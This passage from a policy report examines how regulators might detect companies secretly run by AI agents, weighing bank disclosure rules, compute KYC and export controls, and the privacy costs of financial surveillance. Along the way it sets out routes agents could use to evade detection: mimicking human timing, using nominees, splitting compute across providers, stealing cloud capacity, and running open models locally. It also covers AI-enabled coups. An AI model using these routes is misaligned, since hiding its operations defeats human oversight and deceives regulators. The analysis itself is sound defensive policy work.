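Requiring disclosure could still make nominees more useful to investigators. A company that earned its money lawfully can let agents run its accounts without telling anyone, so a bank has little to report. If applicants had to state on the account form whether software could make payments without a person's approval, a false answer could become an offence. Nominees might demand more money to take that risk, and one who got caught might identify the operator to avoid punishment.

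An honest owner would have less reason to lie, and might look more carefully at what the agent was doing before signing the form. An agent with no principal would be in the worst position, because it would have nobody to sign it. Under the A-corp rules it couldn't lawfully register without a human owner, so it would have to deceive somebody or stay out of the regulated system.

### Finding agents that don't declare

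A bank could look for signs of AI operation in an account's behaviour, such as responding within seconds at any hour or moving through a website faster than a person could. These signs suggest automation, but *Visibility into AI Agents* notes that non-human activity doesn't always come from AI agents. An ordinary payroll program, for example, can pay thousands of employees at two in the morning. An agent could also slow down and act only during office hours, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that better AI may solve the puzzles that websites use to recognise bots.

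A bank could instead phone the owner and ask why the company had bought a particular firm's shares. A nominee who knew nothing about the business might struggle to answer. But North Korean workers have used AI to help them through live job interviews, so a nominee could probably use it to get through a phone call.

Honest declarations could make an imperfect test for AI-run companies more useful. In an invented example, agents run 200,000 of a country's million companies, including the operator's 40. A test recognises 95% of AI-run companies and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If nobody has to declare, the test flags 198,000 companies. If 99% of AI-run companies declare, investigators can set those aside, leaving only 2,000 undeclared ones to find.

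| | No duty to declare | 99% of AI-run companies declare |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared AI-run companies that the test flags | 190,000 | 1,900 |
| Human-run companies that it wrongly flags | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Total on the list | 198,000 | 9,900 |
| Operator's companies on the list | 38 | 38 |
| Operator's share of the list | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 260 |

Investigators could then look for links within the shorter list. If their method again made one false link per million unrelated pairs, the list of 9,900 would produce about 49 false links, compared with about 19,600 for the longer list. Both lists would contain the 703 true pairs formed by the operator's 38 companies. The duty would therefore help expose an operator that ignored it, by removing honest companies from the search.

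This works only if nearly all the honest companies declare. If only half did, the list would still contain about 103,000 names. The 1% error rate is a guess, and it would probably rise as human-run companies handed more routine work to software. Somebody would also need legal authority to combine the results from every bank.

### Where to draw the line

A disclosure rule that covered every company using AI would not help anyone find the AI-run ones, because in some industries it would cover almost every company. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority in which 75% of financial firms already used AI and another 10% planned to within three years. Of the uses that firms reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only a small share were fully autonomous.

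Gong's test is whether software can start, or substantially shape, an economic transaction on somebody's behalf. A simple script that controls a wallet could meet this test, while a chatbot that answers customers' questions would not, however sophisticated it was. Mao and colleagues define an autonomous financial agent more narrowly, as one that uses a language model to plan and carry out transactions without approval for each one. This excludes bots that follow fixed rules, so a company with a rule-based payment script might have to disclose it under Gong's test but not under theirs.

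Mao and colleagues also divide agents into four levels. Agents at the first level only give advice. At the second, they carry out approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people handle the exceptions. At the third, they make a wide range of transactions, and people review the results periodically. At the fourth, people set only the general goals and limits. A duty to declare could reasonably begin at the third level, where agents make most of the day-to-day decisions. But an operator could pay people to click "approve" 200 times a day and claim that its agents were below that level.

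A bank could check a rule about access more easily than one about who really decides. An access rule would require a company to declare any software that could start a payment without a person's approval, even if it never did. The bank could compare the declaration with the permissions it had given the company's software, but it would miss an agent that had the owner's password. The rule would also cover many harmless payroll programs, so the disclosure form would need to separate programs that follow a fixed schedule from agents that choose whom to pay.

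Legislators could exempt small companies to reduce the paperwork, but an operator could then divide its business into companies below the limit. Legislators would also have to decide how to treat owners who don't know whether AI runs their firm. Blycha and colleagues believe that people in most organisations now use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. A director could therefore sign a false declaration in good faith, and would be punished if the law penalised every false answer. Excusing ignorance would avoid this, but a nominee could then claim not to have known.

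## Identity checks and aggregation for rented compute and chips

An AI-run firm's agents always need a computer, even if the firm can go without a bank for a while. The most capable models run on advanced chips, which authorities can count and withhold, as Denton points out. Cloud providers rent these chips by the hour, so they already record how much each customer uses and can cut a customer off at once. Several proposals would therefore require cloud providers to make checks similar to those at banks. Such checks could expose an operator that is hoarding compute and might also reveal where a suspicious firm's agents run.

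### What cloud providers would have to ask

Cloud providers have usually asked customers for little more than an email address and a way to pay. This makes access easier for AI agents, which were good at renting machines in AISI's tests but failed the simulated identity check.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed much stricter checks for a few very large customers. The provider would verify the company's registration, directors and beneficial owners, and ask what the computing power was for. It would then watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose and report high-risk customers, such as a company with no clear source of funding, to the government. Egan and Heim mention in a footnote that the customer might be an AI agent looking for machines to copy itself onto, so providers should make sure a legitimate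 legal entity is behind each account. Each of the 40 companies in the invented example is a legal entity, so this check alone wouldn't stop them.

The checks would begin once a customer's total use approached the amount needed to train a model like GPT-4, which Egan and Heim estimated would cost about $50 million. They expected this threshold to cover only a handful of models. They left out the computing power used to run finished models, which an operator's agents would mostly need.

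The US government's proposal was much broader. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would have required US cloud providers to collect every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. There was no minimum size, and free trials were included. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

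But providers would have had to verify only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. If the 40 companies had claimed to be American and American-owned, their providers would have kept the details without having to check them. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025. President Trump had by then revoked one of the two executive orders behind the rule.

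Arnold's proposal comes closest to covering AI-run firms. He wants cloud providers to verify clients who rent enough high-performance capacity to run networks of agents, whether or not those clients train models. He doesn't say how much capacity that is. Depending on the threshold, the rule could cover thousands of ordinary software companies or miss every company in the example.

A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, was introduced in Congress in June 2026. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). A provider would have no reason to report a customer renting 25 chips unless it noticed something odd.

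### The rule now in force

The United States has since regulated rented compute through its export controls, mainly because of China. American companies could not sell the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but Chinese companies could apparently rent time on the same chips elsewhere. BIS had said since 2009 that providing computing power was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

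BIS changed course with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies to later holders of the chips, including data centres that had no part in importing them. Centres that already exceed the set amount have 90 days to get a licence.

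The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

and about 760 of these chips would reach the limit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this notably low. Under an earlier rule, companies could ship more than twice as much without a licence.

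The supplier has to ask whether the data centre's customers come from the restricted countries. If the centre won't or can't answer adequately, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a violation, unless the supplier can resolve the doubt (Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)). This pressures the data centre to learn who its customers are, because it could otherwise lose its supply of chips.

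The rule also partly avoids having to prove that separate companies are one actor. BIS adds up the computing power that a data centre provides to all the restricted companies it serves, whether or not they are connected. It does the same across "linked data centers", which share work as if they were one. If the 40 companies were all Chinese and rented H100s in one building, their 15.8 million TPP would exceed the limit even if nobody showed that they had a common operator. This works because a data centre can ask companies for their home country. Adding up the computing power of secretly AI-run companies in the same way would require somebody to know which companies those were.

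The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale doubts whether existing law supports every part of it. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over rented compute, which suggests it once thought it needed a new law. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it had been stalled in the Senate for more than ten months when Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* appeared in November 2026.

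A narrower rule from January 2026 covers some chips that the United States allows companies to send to China. The buyer must use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

### Why 25 chips look ordinary

Suppose each of the 40 companies rents its 25 chips, all H100s, from a different provider. The table compares these chips with four thresholds, two of which come from a January 2025 export rule that BIS has since rescinded. One applied to chips shipped to a single buyer in a year (Faegre Drinker, 2025), and the other to the training of certain AI models (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025). GPT-4's training figure is an outside estimate. The times assume every chip runs at full speed without a break, which no real customer achieves.

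| Threshold | One company, 25 chips | All 40, 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million TPP (November 2026 rule) | 0.4 million | 15.8 million |
| 26.9 million TPP a year (rescinded) | 0.4 million | 15.8 million |
| About 2 × 10^25 operations (roughly GPT-4) | 25 years to reach | 8 months to reach |
| 10^26 operations (rescinded) | 127 years to reach | 3.2 years to reach |

No single company comes near any of these limits. Together, the companies would pass the 12 million limit, but that limit applies only to customers from the restricted countries, and an investigator would have to link 31 of the 40 companies to show that they had passed it. Together they would also reach Egan and Heim's threshold within a year, if someone added up their use and if running finished models counted.

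Egan and Heim expected most customers to fall far below the threshold and a few to fall far above it. That is reasonable for training, because developers want thousands of chips connected in one place so that the chips can exchange data quickly. A developer who split the work among 40 providers would lose much of that speed. But agents that manage different companies' accounts can run in different buildings, so an operator can divide its chips among providers with almost no loss of speed.

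It may also need far fewer than 1,000. MiniMax claims that one of its models can run for about a dollar an hour, and at that rate 40 agents working day and night would cost $960 a day. The same companies move $4 million a day. An operator that bought access to a commercial model wouldn't need to rent any chips. Its computing would be included in the AI company's cloud bill, and only the AI company could see its accounts. Cato's objection that questioning an AI company's customers mostly identifies the honest ones would then apply again.

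Compute checks are therefore better suited to finding an operator that hoards chips than one that uses a few to run its businesses. An operator would find it hard to explain 1,000 chips as hardware for office software, but not 25.

### What a shared register would need

A register that all providers contributed to could in principle add up the 1,000 chips. But providers would have to report customers renting as few as 25 chips, giving up the high threshold that makes Egan and Heim's scheme cheap. They would also have to use a common unit, such as chip-hours multiplied by TPP, and record the dates of each rental. Without dates, the register could count one company that moved its 25 chips between four providers as four companies with 100 chips in total.

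Even a complete register would at first list 40 customers with 25 chips each and 40 different owners. Linking them would require details that the companies had in common. The 2024 proposal would have required collecting two useful ones, the source of payment and the IP addresses used to manage the account. If the same bank account paid several of the bills, the link between those companies would be obvious. If each company paid from its own account, the register would have to include bank records showing where the money came from.

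Rival cloud providers may also break US competition law if they share customer information. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on this, and note that officials have already said properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threats is unlikely to cause problems. They suggest a cryptographic method, private set intersection, that lets two providers find the entries their lists have in common without seeing the rest of each other's lists. The method only finds entries that match, so two providers that compared company names or owners would find no overlap among the 40.

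Providers can check whether several accounts on their own systems belong to one customer, and Egan and Heim think many already do so to enforce their terms of service. This would help if the operator used one provider for several companies, but not if each company used a different provider.

### Chips that nobody is counting

The register would miss chips outside the rental market, and there is good evidence that advanced chips end up in places where they aren't allowed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips after the United States tightened its limits on sales to China. Much of that demand came from data centres that rented computing power to Chinese companies. The article adds that some chips probably went on to China, although there was little reason to smuggle them when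 renting seemed to be legal.

*New US rules aim to close loophole*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that some restricted chips turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom, a Chinese telephone company, and mentions continuing claims of black-market sales. In November 2026 Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from outside China, and it requires official partners to join a system that tracks their chips. The new US rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to the same four countries and Brazil, because BIS thinks the risk of diversion there is too high. American buyers are exempt.

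These reports show that chips leak, but not how many. Even a small leak could matter. If the world had ten million advanced chips (a round number, not an estimate) and authorities could account for 99.9% of them, 10,000 would be missing, ten times as many as the operator uses. However, the known leaks supplied large companies with urgent needs and staff to run the machines. An agent with no principal could not unload a server from a lorry, so it would have to pay somebody who could later describe the job.

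Resale leaves a similar gap without any smuggling. Foreign resellers who rent capacity from American providers may not record who their own customers are, which is why BIS wanted in 2024 to make providers require resellers to check customers' identities. If the 40 companies rented through a reseller, they might appear in the main provider's records as part of one account, along with the reseller's other customers.

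### Costs and ways round the checks

Cloud companies told BIS that identity checks would be expensive, and some doubted they would stop skilled attackers. BIS offered to let small resellers use a larger provider's procedures and to exempt firms that followed approved security practices. Egan and Heim would limit the cost by confining the full checks to a few customers of very large providers. They suggest combining the two approaches, with light checks for everybody and strict ones for the largest users. The 40 companies would face only the light checks, so spending more on strict ones wouldn't help find them.

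Another common objection is that customers would move to foreign clouds. The November 2026 rule partly addresses this, because it applies to data centres outside the United States if they use chips covered by American export law. Washington could use the same leverage to demand identity checks for everyone who rents such chips, not just customers from China. Governments and companies that value privacy would probably resist, and operators of data centres with Chinese-made chips might advertise looser checks. Egan and Heim recommend persuading other countries to adopt matching rules before threatening to withhold chips.

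Agents could also steal compute. If an agent breaks into a company's cloud account, a perfect identity check leads to the victim. But the victim gets the bill. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for each chip, 25 stolen chips would add

25 × $3 × 24 × 30 = $54,000

to a month's costs, which a small firm should notice and a very large one might not. The provider could also see a jump in use from an account that normally did little. Theft of this kind is easier to detect than most covert accumulation because somebody is losing money.

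The hardest case is an operator that doesn't need advanced chips. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss capable models that take little computing power to train, and they expect that regulators may have to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Anyone can download an open model and run it on an ordinary computer without a provider tracking their usage or a seller having a reason to ask who they are. Such a model may plan worse than the best commercial ones, but running a company that buys a few shares each week mostly involves reading accounts, filling in forms and answering the bank's emails. A regulator couldn't set a threshold low enough to cover that work without also covering most people's laptops.

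## What wider surveillance costs in privacy, access and concentrated power

Financial rules have the same problem as compute rules. To notice 40 small companies among a million, a government would have to collect more information about all of them and about the people who own and use them. American law allows much of this collection without a warrant.

### American law on bank records

The US Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, usually by requiring the police to get a warrant. But the Supreme Court decided in the 1970s that this protection hardly covers bank records. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), banks, depositors and civil liberties campaigners challenged the Bank Secrecy Act. The Court upheld the Act's requirements that banks keep records and report large cash transactions. It didn't rule on the depositors' privacy claims, because none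 of them claimed to have made a transaction large enough to report. Justice Lewis Powell voted with the majority but warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions.

Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the Court considered a suspected bootlegger whose cheques and deposit slips investigators had subpoenaed from his banks. It held that he couldn't reasonably expect privacy in records he had voluntarily shared with a bank, a principle known as the third-party doctrine. In 1978 Congress required federal agencies, in most cases, to tell customers about a request for their records so that they could challenge it, but suspicious activity reports are exempt.

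*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine without overruling *Miller*. The Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a week of someone's location records from a phone company, because the records reveal so much and people don't really choose to share them. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Court extended this to two hours of location data held by Google, but the majority again treated bank records as a different and more limited kind of information.

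Some of its reasoning would fit banking anyway. The Court thought phone users don't truly share their location, because they can hardly live a modern life without a phone. People can hardly live one without a bank account either. The Court also held that taking only two hours of data from an "all-encompassing database" didn't make the intrusion small. By the same reasoning, an agency that could search everyone's payments wouldn't make the intrusion small by taking only a few records. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, asked whether the Court seriously believed that most Americans expect no privacy in their bank records. But lower courts have to follow *Miller* until the Supreme Court overrules it. In 2024 a federal appeals court applied the doctrine to a Coinbase customer's records, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear his appeal.

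### The $200 order

Powell's warning became relevant in March 2025, when FinCEN ordered money services businesses (which cash cheques and wire money) in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200, rather than the usual $10,000. The Treasury wanted leads on drug cartels.

Novedades y Servicios, a small shop in San Diego, had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026), a FinCEN order covered at least 99% of its business. The owner, who usually has one person on duty, estimated that the required reports would take an extra 14 to 17 hours a day. Her other figures suggest they could take even longer, because the shop handles 2,200 to 2,500 transactions a month, or 73 to 83 a day. At her estimate of 25 minutes per report, reporting each transaction separately would take 30 to 35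 hours a day, though perhaps she expected some reports to cover several transactions.

The order applied to the shop for about a week. In that time the owner lost 50% to 60% of the customers she explained it to. Some were afraid that the government would put them on a list of criminals. Others planned to use shops outside the area, one of them a five-minute drive away. The Treasury had predicted this kind of evasion in 1989, when it said that such orders should be confidential because criminals would otherwise move to another branch, but FinCEN published this one.

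In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an injunction against the order. It found that FinCEN had probably made a general rule without the public consultation the law requires, and had ignored the cost to businesses. One judge dissented because he thought the lower court had relied on blanket claims of financial harm. The majority declined to rule on the Fourth Amendment, so the question of customers' privacy is still undecided, as it was in 1974. FinCEN could try again after consulting the public and estimating the costs.

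Judges in Texas also blocked the order for the businesses that sued there. At a hearing in November 2025, one appeals judge suggested that FinCEN's choice of ZIP codes was "random", according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Grilled on Reporting Order Targeting Border Businesses* (2025).

### The European approach

European law gives bank records stronger protection in principle. In *M.N. and Others v. San Marino* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights held that a person's bank records are part of their private life, and that someone whose records the authorities copy must have an effective way to object. EU data protection law also requires anyone who collects personal data to have a specific purpose and to collect only the data necessary for it.

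The EU's highest court has applied similar principles to mass surveillance. In 2014 it struck down a law that made telecoms companies store everyone's call records. In a 2022 ruling on airline passenger data, it accepted automated screening but ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. A self-learning model that searched everyone's payments for hidden AI operators might be unlawful for the same reason.

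The two systems are closer in practice than this suggests, because European banks also report suspicions to the state without a warrant. The EU also requires each member state to have a national system that lets authorities look up who holds which bank account, and the United States has no equivalent. Germany built its system after the September 11 attacks, mainly to fight terrorism and money laundering. Officials now make around a million searches a year through the federal tax office, many of them to help collect debts.

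### Customers whom banks would rather not serve

Compliance is expensive, and small banks spend proportionately more on it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined 11 US banks and found that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the four smallest in 2018 and less than 1% at the three largest. A new duty to look for AI-run accounts would probably also cost small banks proportionately more, unless they could buy the monitoring cheaply.

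Customers pay too, because a bank can avoid the cost of watching somebody by closing the account. Suppose that an account earns the bank R a year, monitoring it costs c, and there is a chance p that the customer will cause a fine F. The bank gains by closing the account if

R < c + p × F

If a money transfer shop earns a bank $3,000 a year, monitoring it costs $2,000 and the possible fine is $10 million, the bank is better off without the shop once the yearly chance of a fine exceeds one in 10,000. The shop's owner may be honest and unable to find another bank, but the bank's calculation includes neither fact.

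Surveys suggest that banks do reason this way, a practice often called "de-risking". In 2018 the GAO estimated that about 80% of banks near the south-western border had recently closed accounts because of money laundering risk. In a 2015 World Bank survey, 28% of the money transfer companies that replied had lost access to banking, as had 45% of their agents. Low profits may explain some of these closures, and companies with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

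The border shops' customers are often migrants. Wimer (2025), of the Institute for Justice, which represents Novedades, says many customers have no bank account and use the shops to cash wages or send money to family. If a shop closes, they may have to pay more elsewhere or use an informal dealer who files no reports.

Charities have similar trouble. A 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network found that two-thirds of US non-profits working abroad had problems with banks, mostly delayed transfers, and that 42% sometimes carried cash instead. Cash is harder to trace, so stricter checks made some legitimate money less visible. In October 2026, Newsroom America carried FinCEN's announcement of a new notice on charities exploited for illicit activity and an alert on cross-border payments through money services businesses. If banks respond as they have to earlier warnings, they will probably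 look harder at both charities and money services businesses.

Official lists of excluded people also contain errors. Britain told banks in 2014 to refuse current accounts to people on a list of illegal migrants. Inspectors later checked a sample of refusals and found that about 10% of the people should not have been on the list. A list of suspected AI-run accounts would probably have a higher error rate, since immigration officials at least had a file on each person.

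### Leaks and new uses

Collected data also attracts new users. In Arizona, a settlement with the money transfer company Western Union gave investigators records of payments between border states and Mexico. The database of these records grew to roughly 150 million transfers, and hundreds of law enforcement agencies could search it without a warrant. Most of the public learned about it only in 2022, when Senator Ron Wyden objected. Police use of Google's location data grew in a similar way. According to the Supreme Court, Google received its first request for every phone near a crime scene in 2016, then 982 such requests in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

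Insiders leak financial data. A senior adviser at FinCEN gave a journalist a large number of suspicious activity reports, which became the basis of the "FinCEN Files" in 2020. An IRS contractor leaked the tax records of thousands of wealthy Americans to news organisations. Both went to prison. The FinCEN leak also benefited the public somewhat by exposing banks that had kept moving money for customers they suspected.

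Criminals can also buy access. In 2025 Coinbase disclosed that bribed support workers had handed over data on more than 69,000 customers, including images of identity documents. An AI operator could use leaked data like this to impersonate real people.

### Who controls the view

The harms so far come from mistakes, theft and caution. A more serious danger is deliberate abuse by whoever runs the system. Denton's tools include prearranged powers to refuse service, and a government that can cut off a rogue agent in seconds could do the same to a newspaper or an opposition party.

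Governments have already used financial controls against opponents. In 2019 Russian investigators opened a case under existing money laundering law against the foundation of Alexei Navalny, the country's leading opposition politician, and froze accounts belonging to his organisation and its regional offices.

Democracies have also cut people off from financial services with little warning. In February 2022 Canada used emergency powers to freeze more than 200 accounts linked to truck drivers' protests, without court orders. Two years later a federal judge ruled that the government had acted unlawfully, and an appeal court agreed. In August 2025 the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, over the court's case against Israel's prime minister. He later said he had lost access to payment cards and many online services because of the sanctions,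 even in Europe. His case shows the reach of the financial hubs that Farrell and Newman describe.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why AI could make such abuse easier. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems loyal to one leader could replace them. The paper focuses mainly on military force and control of the most capable AI, but the argument also applies to financial surveillance, which has always needed staff. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants.

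Suppose that somebody wants to read through 100 million bank accounts once a year, at ten minutes each. That takes

100 million × 10 minutes ≈ 16.7 million hours

or about 8,300 people working full time, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist. If software could do the job for five cents an account, it would cost $5 million and nobody would need to know whose accounts it was looking for. The five cents is a guess, but even at a dollar an account the price wouldn't stop a government. The false alarms that currently protect people by swamping investigators would matter less, since software could work through those too.

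Private firms would share in this power. The Cato Institute notes that US law lets the Treasury designate a financial firm as an "agent of the United States Government", and warns that customer checks could quietly turn AI companies into government agents too. Banks have already been accused of using their discretion for political ends. In 2023 the private bank Coutts closed the account of the British politician Nigel Farage, and its internal papers discussed his views. In January 2026 President Trump sued JPMorgan Chase, claiming that it had closed his accounts for political reasons, which the bank denied.

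Political account closures are hard to count because banks rarely explain their decisions and suspicious activity reports are secret. After the Farage case, Britain's financial regulator asked banks about closures and found no evidence that they had closed accounts mainly over customers' political views, but it relied on the banks' own answers. Customers can't easily tell a political closure from a false alarm, and a bank could conceal a political motive by claiming a false alarm.

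### The defenders' reply

The courts did restrain some of these abuses. A judge in San Diego blocked the $200 order about a week after it took effect. The Canadian banks unfroze most of the accounts within days. Federal agencies generally need a subpoena or other formal request to obtain a particular customer's records, and leaking a suspicious activity report is a crime. But these safeguards work best when the victim knows what happened, and a person whom software had quietly placed under closer watch would have nothing to take to court.

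The defenders' better argument is that concealed wealth is also a form of power, and leaving it hidden favors whoever holds it. In 2015 investigators in Malaysia traced nearly $700 million to the bank accounts of the prime minister, Najib Razak. Without bank records, the public might never have learned of it. An AI operator that held 8% of one company, and perhaps similar stakes in many others, could influence elections or supply chains without anyone being accountable. A small group preparing the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe might also need to hide its spending on computing power.

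The Malaysian case also supports the critics. Najib removed the attorney general who was investigating the money, and the replacement cleared him. He lost power only after journalists published leaked documents, US prosecutors went after assets bought with stolen money, and voters turned against him. The records helped because people outside his control had copies. Surveillance that only the government can see might expose its rivals but not the government itself.

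### Thresholds and rules for companies

A high reporting threshold is the simplest way to spare ordinary people, but inflation can undo that protection if nobody adjusts the threshold. The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions dates from 1972 and would be well over $70,000 today if it had kept up with prices. The GAO estimated in 2024 that adjusting it for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90%. That would reduce the burden on customers and banks, but it wouldn't help expose an operator that already keeps each payment small.

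For shares, a lower reporting threshold could help without affecting many households. EU rules already require investors who bet against a company to notify the regulator privately once their net position, including derivatives, reaches 0.1% of the company's shares. If the same rule covered investors who bet on a rise, each of the 40 companies, with 0.2% in shares and 0.3% in swaps, would have to report. In a firm worth $10 billion, nobody would have to report a position below $10 million. The short-selling rule shows that such a rule is workable, but it depends on investors reporting honestly, and there is no evidence that it exposes groups whose members pose as unrelated investors.

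Governments could also put reporting duties on companies instead of people. US courts have long given companies weaker privacy rights than individuals, so such duties face fewer legal obstacles. They also fit the problem, because the 40 companies hold the assets. But most companies are tiny, and reporting on them usually means reporting on a person, which is why the EU's highest court closed the ownership registers to the general public. FinCEN estimated that a US company with a simple structure would spend about $85 on its first ownership report, but the cash order would have cost Novedades, also a company, far more. The cost depends largely on whether a company has to report once a year or every time a customer walks in.

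### Proving one fact at a time

Cryptography can let someone prove a single fact without handing over the document behind it. This could help with the limit on accounts per person, which otherwise requires banks to share customers' names. Each person would receive a secret number s with their digital identity. To open account number i, their phone would compute a tag

tag = F(s, i)

where F is a function that nobody can run backwards to find s. The phone would also prove that i was no higher than the limit and that s came from a genuine credential, without revealing s. With a limit of two, a person could produce only two tags, and a third application would repeat one of them. Banks would need to share only a list of used tags, which contains no names.

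Technologists have built systems of this kind, and by the end of 2026 EU countries must offer citizens a digital identity wallet that lets them choose which facts to reveal. But people can sell their credentials. World, a company that scans people's irises to verify that each is a unique person, uses similar tags, and by 2023 traders were selling accounts that other people had verified. An operator could likewise pay nominees for their credentials. The tags would limit how many accounts each nominee could open but would not show who was paying the nominees.

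A related method adds up private figures. Suppose three banks hold 10%, 12% and 9% of a company's shares to hedge swaps with one client. Each bank splits its figure into three random parts that add up to it, such as 50, −75 and 35 for the first bank, then keeps one part and sends one to each of the other banks. Each bank then announces the sum of the parts it holds. The three sums add up to 31%, and no bank has seen another's figure. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which the parts reveal nothing. The technology is arguably proven, since Estonia used a similar technique in 2015 to link tax and education records. It might have warned Archegos's banks about their client's total, but the 40 companies would still look like 40 separate clients.

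### Logs that somebody else keeps

If officials must leave a record of every search, an auditor can catch those who look up a neighbour or a rival. There is decent evidence that logs help expose misuse. In 2016 the Associated Press counted more than 325 cases over three years in which American police employees were fired, were suspended or resigned after misusing databases. Estonia also lets citizens check many of their own records to see which agencies have looked at them.

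Logs are weaker against someone who plans ahead. The IRS contractor made broad searches so that his real purpose wouldn't stand out. A log also offers little protection from the head of the agency that keeps it, so a court, a legislature or another body that the agency can't dismiss should hold a copy. AI software that can read 100 million accounts could also review every search that officials make of them.

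An intermediary willing to refuse can be an even stronger check. In Chatrie's case, police at first wanted more data and names for all 19 phones near the robbery. According to Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's separate opinion, they cut the list to nine only because Google insisted. Even then, the data showed three people's trips to places such as homes, a school and a hospital. In July 2025 Google moved the location records onto users' own phones, and it says it can no longer answer such requests. That change is the strongest privacy protection here, because officials can't misuse data that nobody has collected, but it also ended a method that had helped to solve crimes. Banks can't easily do the same, because they need customers' payment records to run their accounts.

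### Expiry dates

By law, the border order could last at most 180 days, although FinCEN could renew it. The table shows what happened each time.

| In force | Reports start at | States covered |
|---|---|---|
| April to September 2025 | $200 | California, Texas |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | $1,000 | Arizona, California, Texas |
| March to September 2026 | $1,000 | Arizona, California, New Mexico, Texas |
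| September 2026 to March 2027 | $1,000 | New Mexico, Texas |

FinCEN renewed the order three times and twice extended it to more places. It dropped California and Arizona only after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, according to the Institute for Justice's *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026). The time limit may still have helped a little, because the first renewal gave FinCEN an occasion to raise the threshold from $200 to $1,000, though FinCEN was also under pressure from lawsuits.

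The data also outlasts the order, because businesses must keep their records for at least five years after the last renewal ends, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses Along the Southwest* (2026). An expiry date would be a stronger limit if renewal needed a vote in Congress and the government had to delete the records of people it had never investigated. Deletion would make it harder to find an AI operator whose 40 companies might look related only after several years of payments. But keeping the records would let a future government look back through the payments of people who had done nothing unusual at the time.
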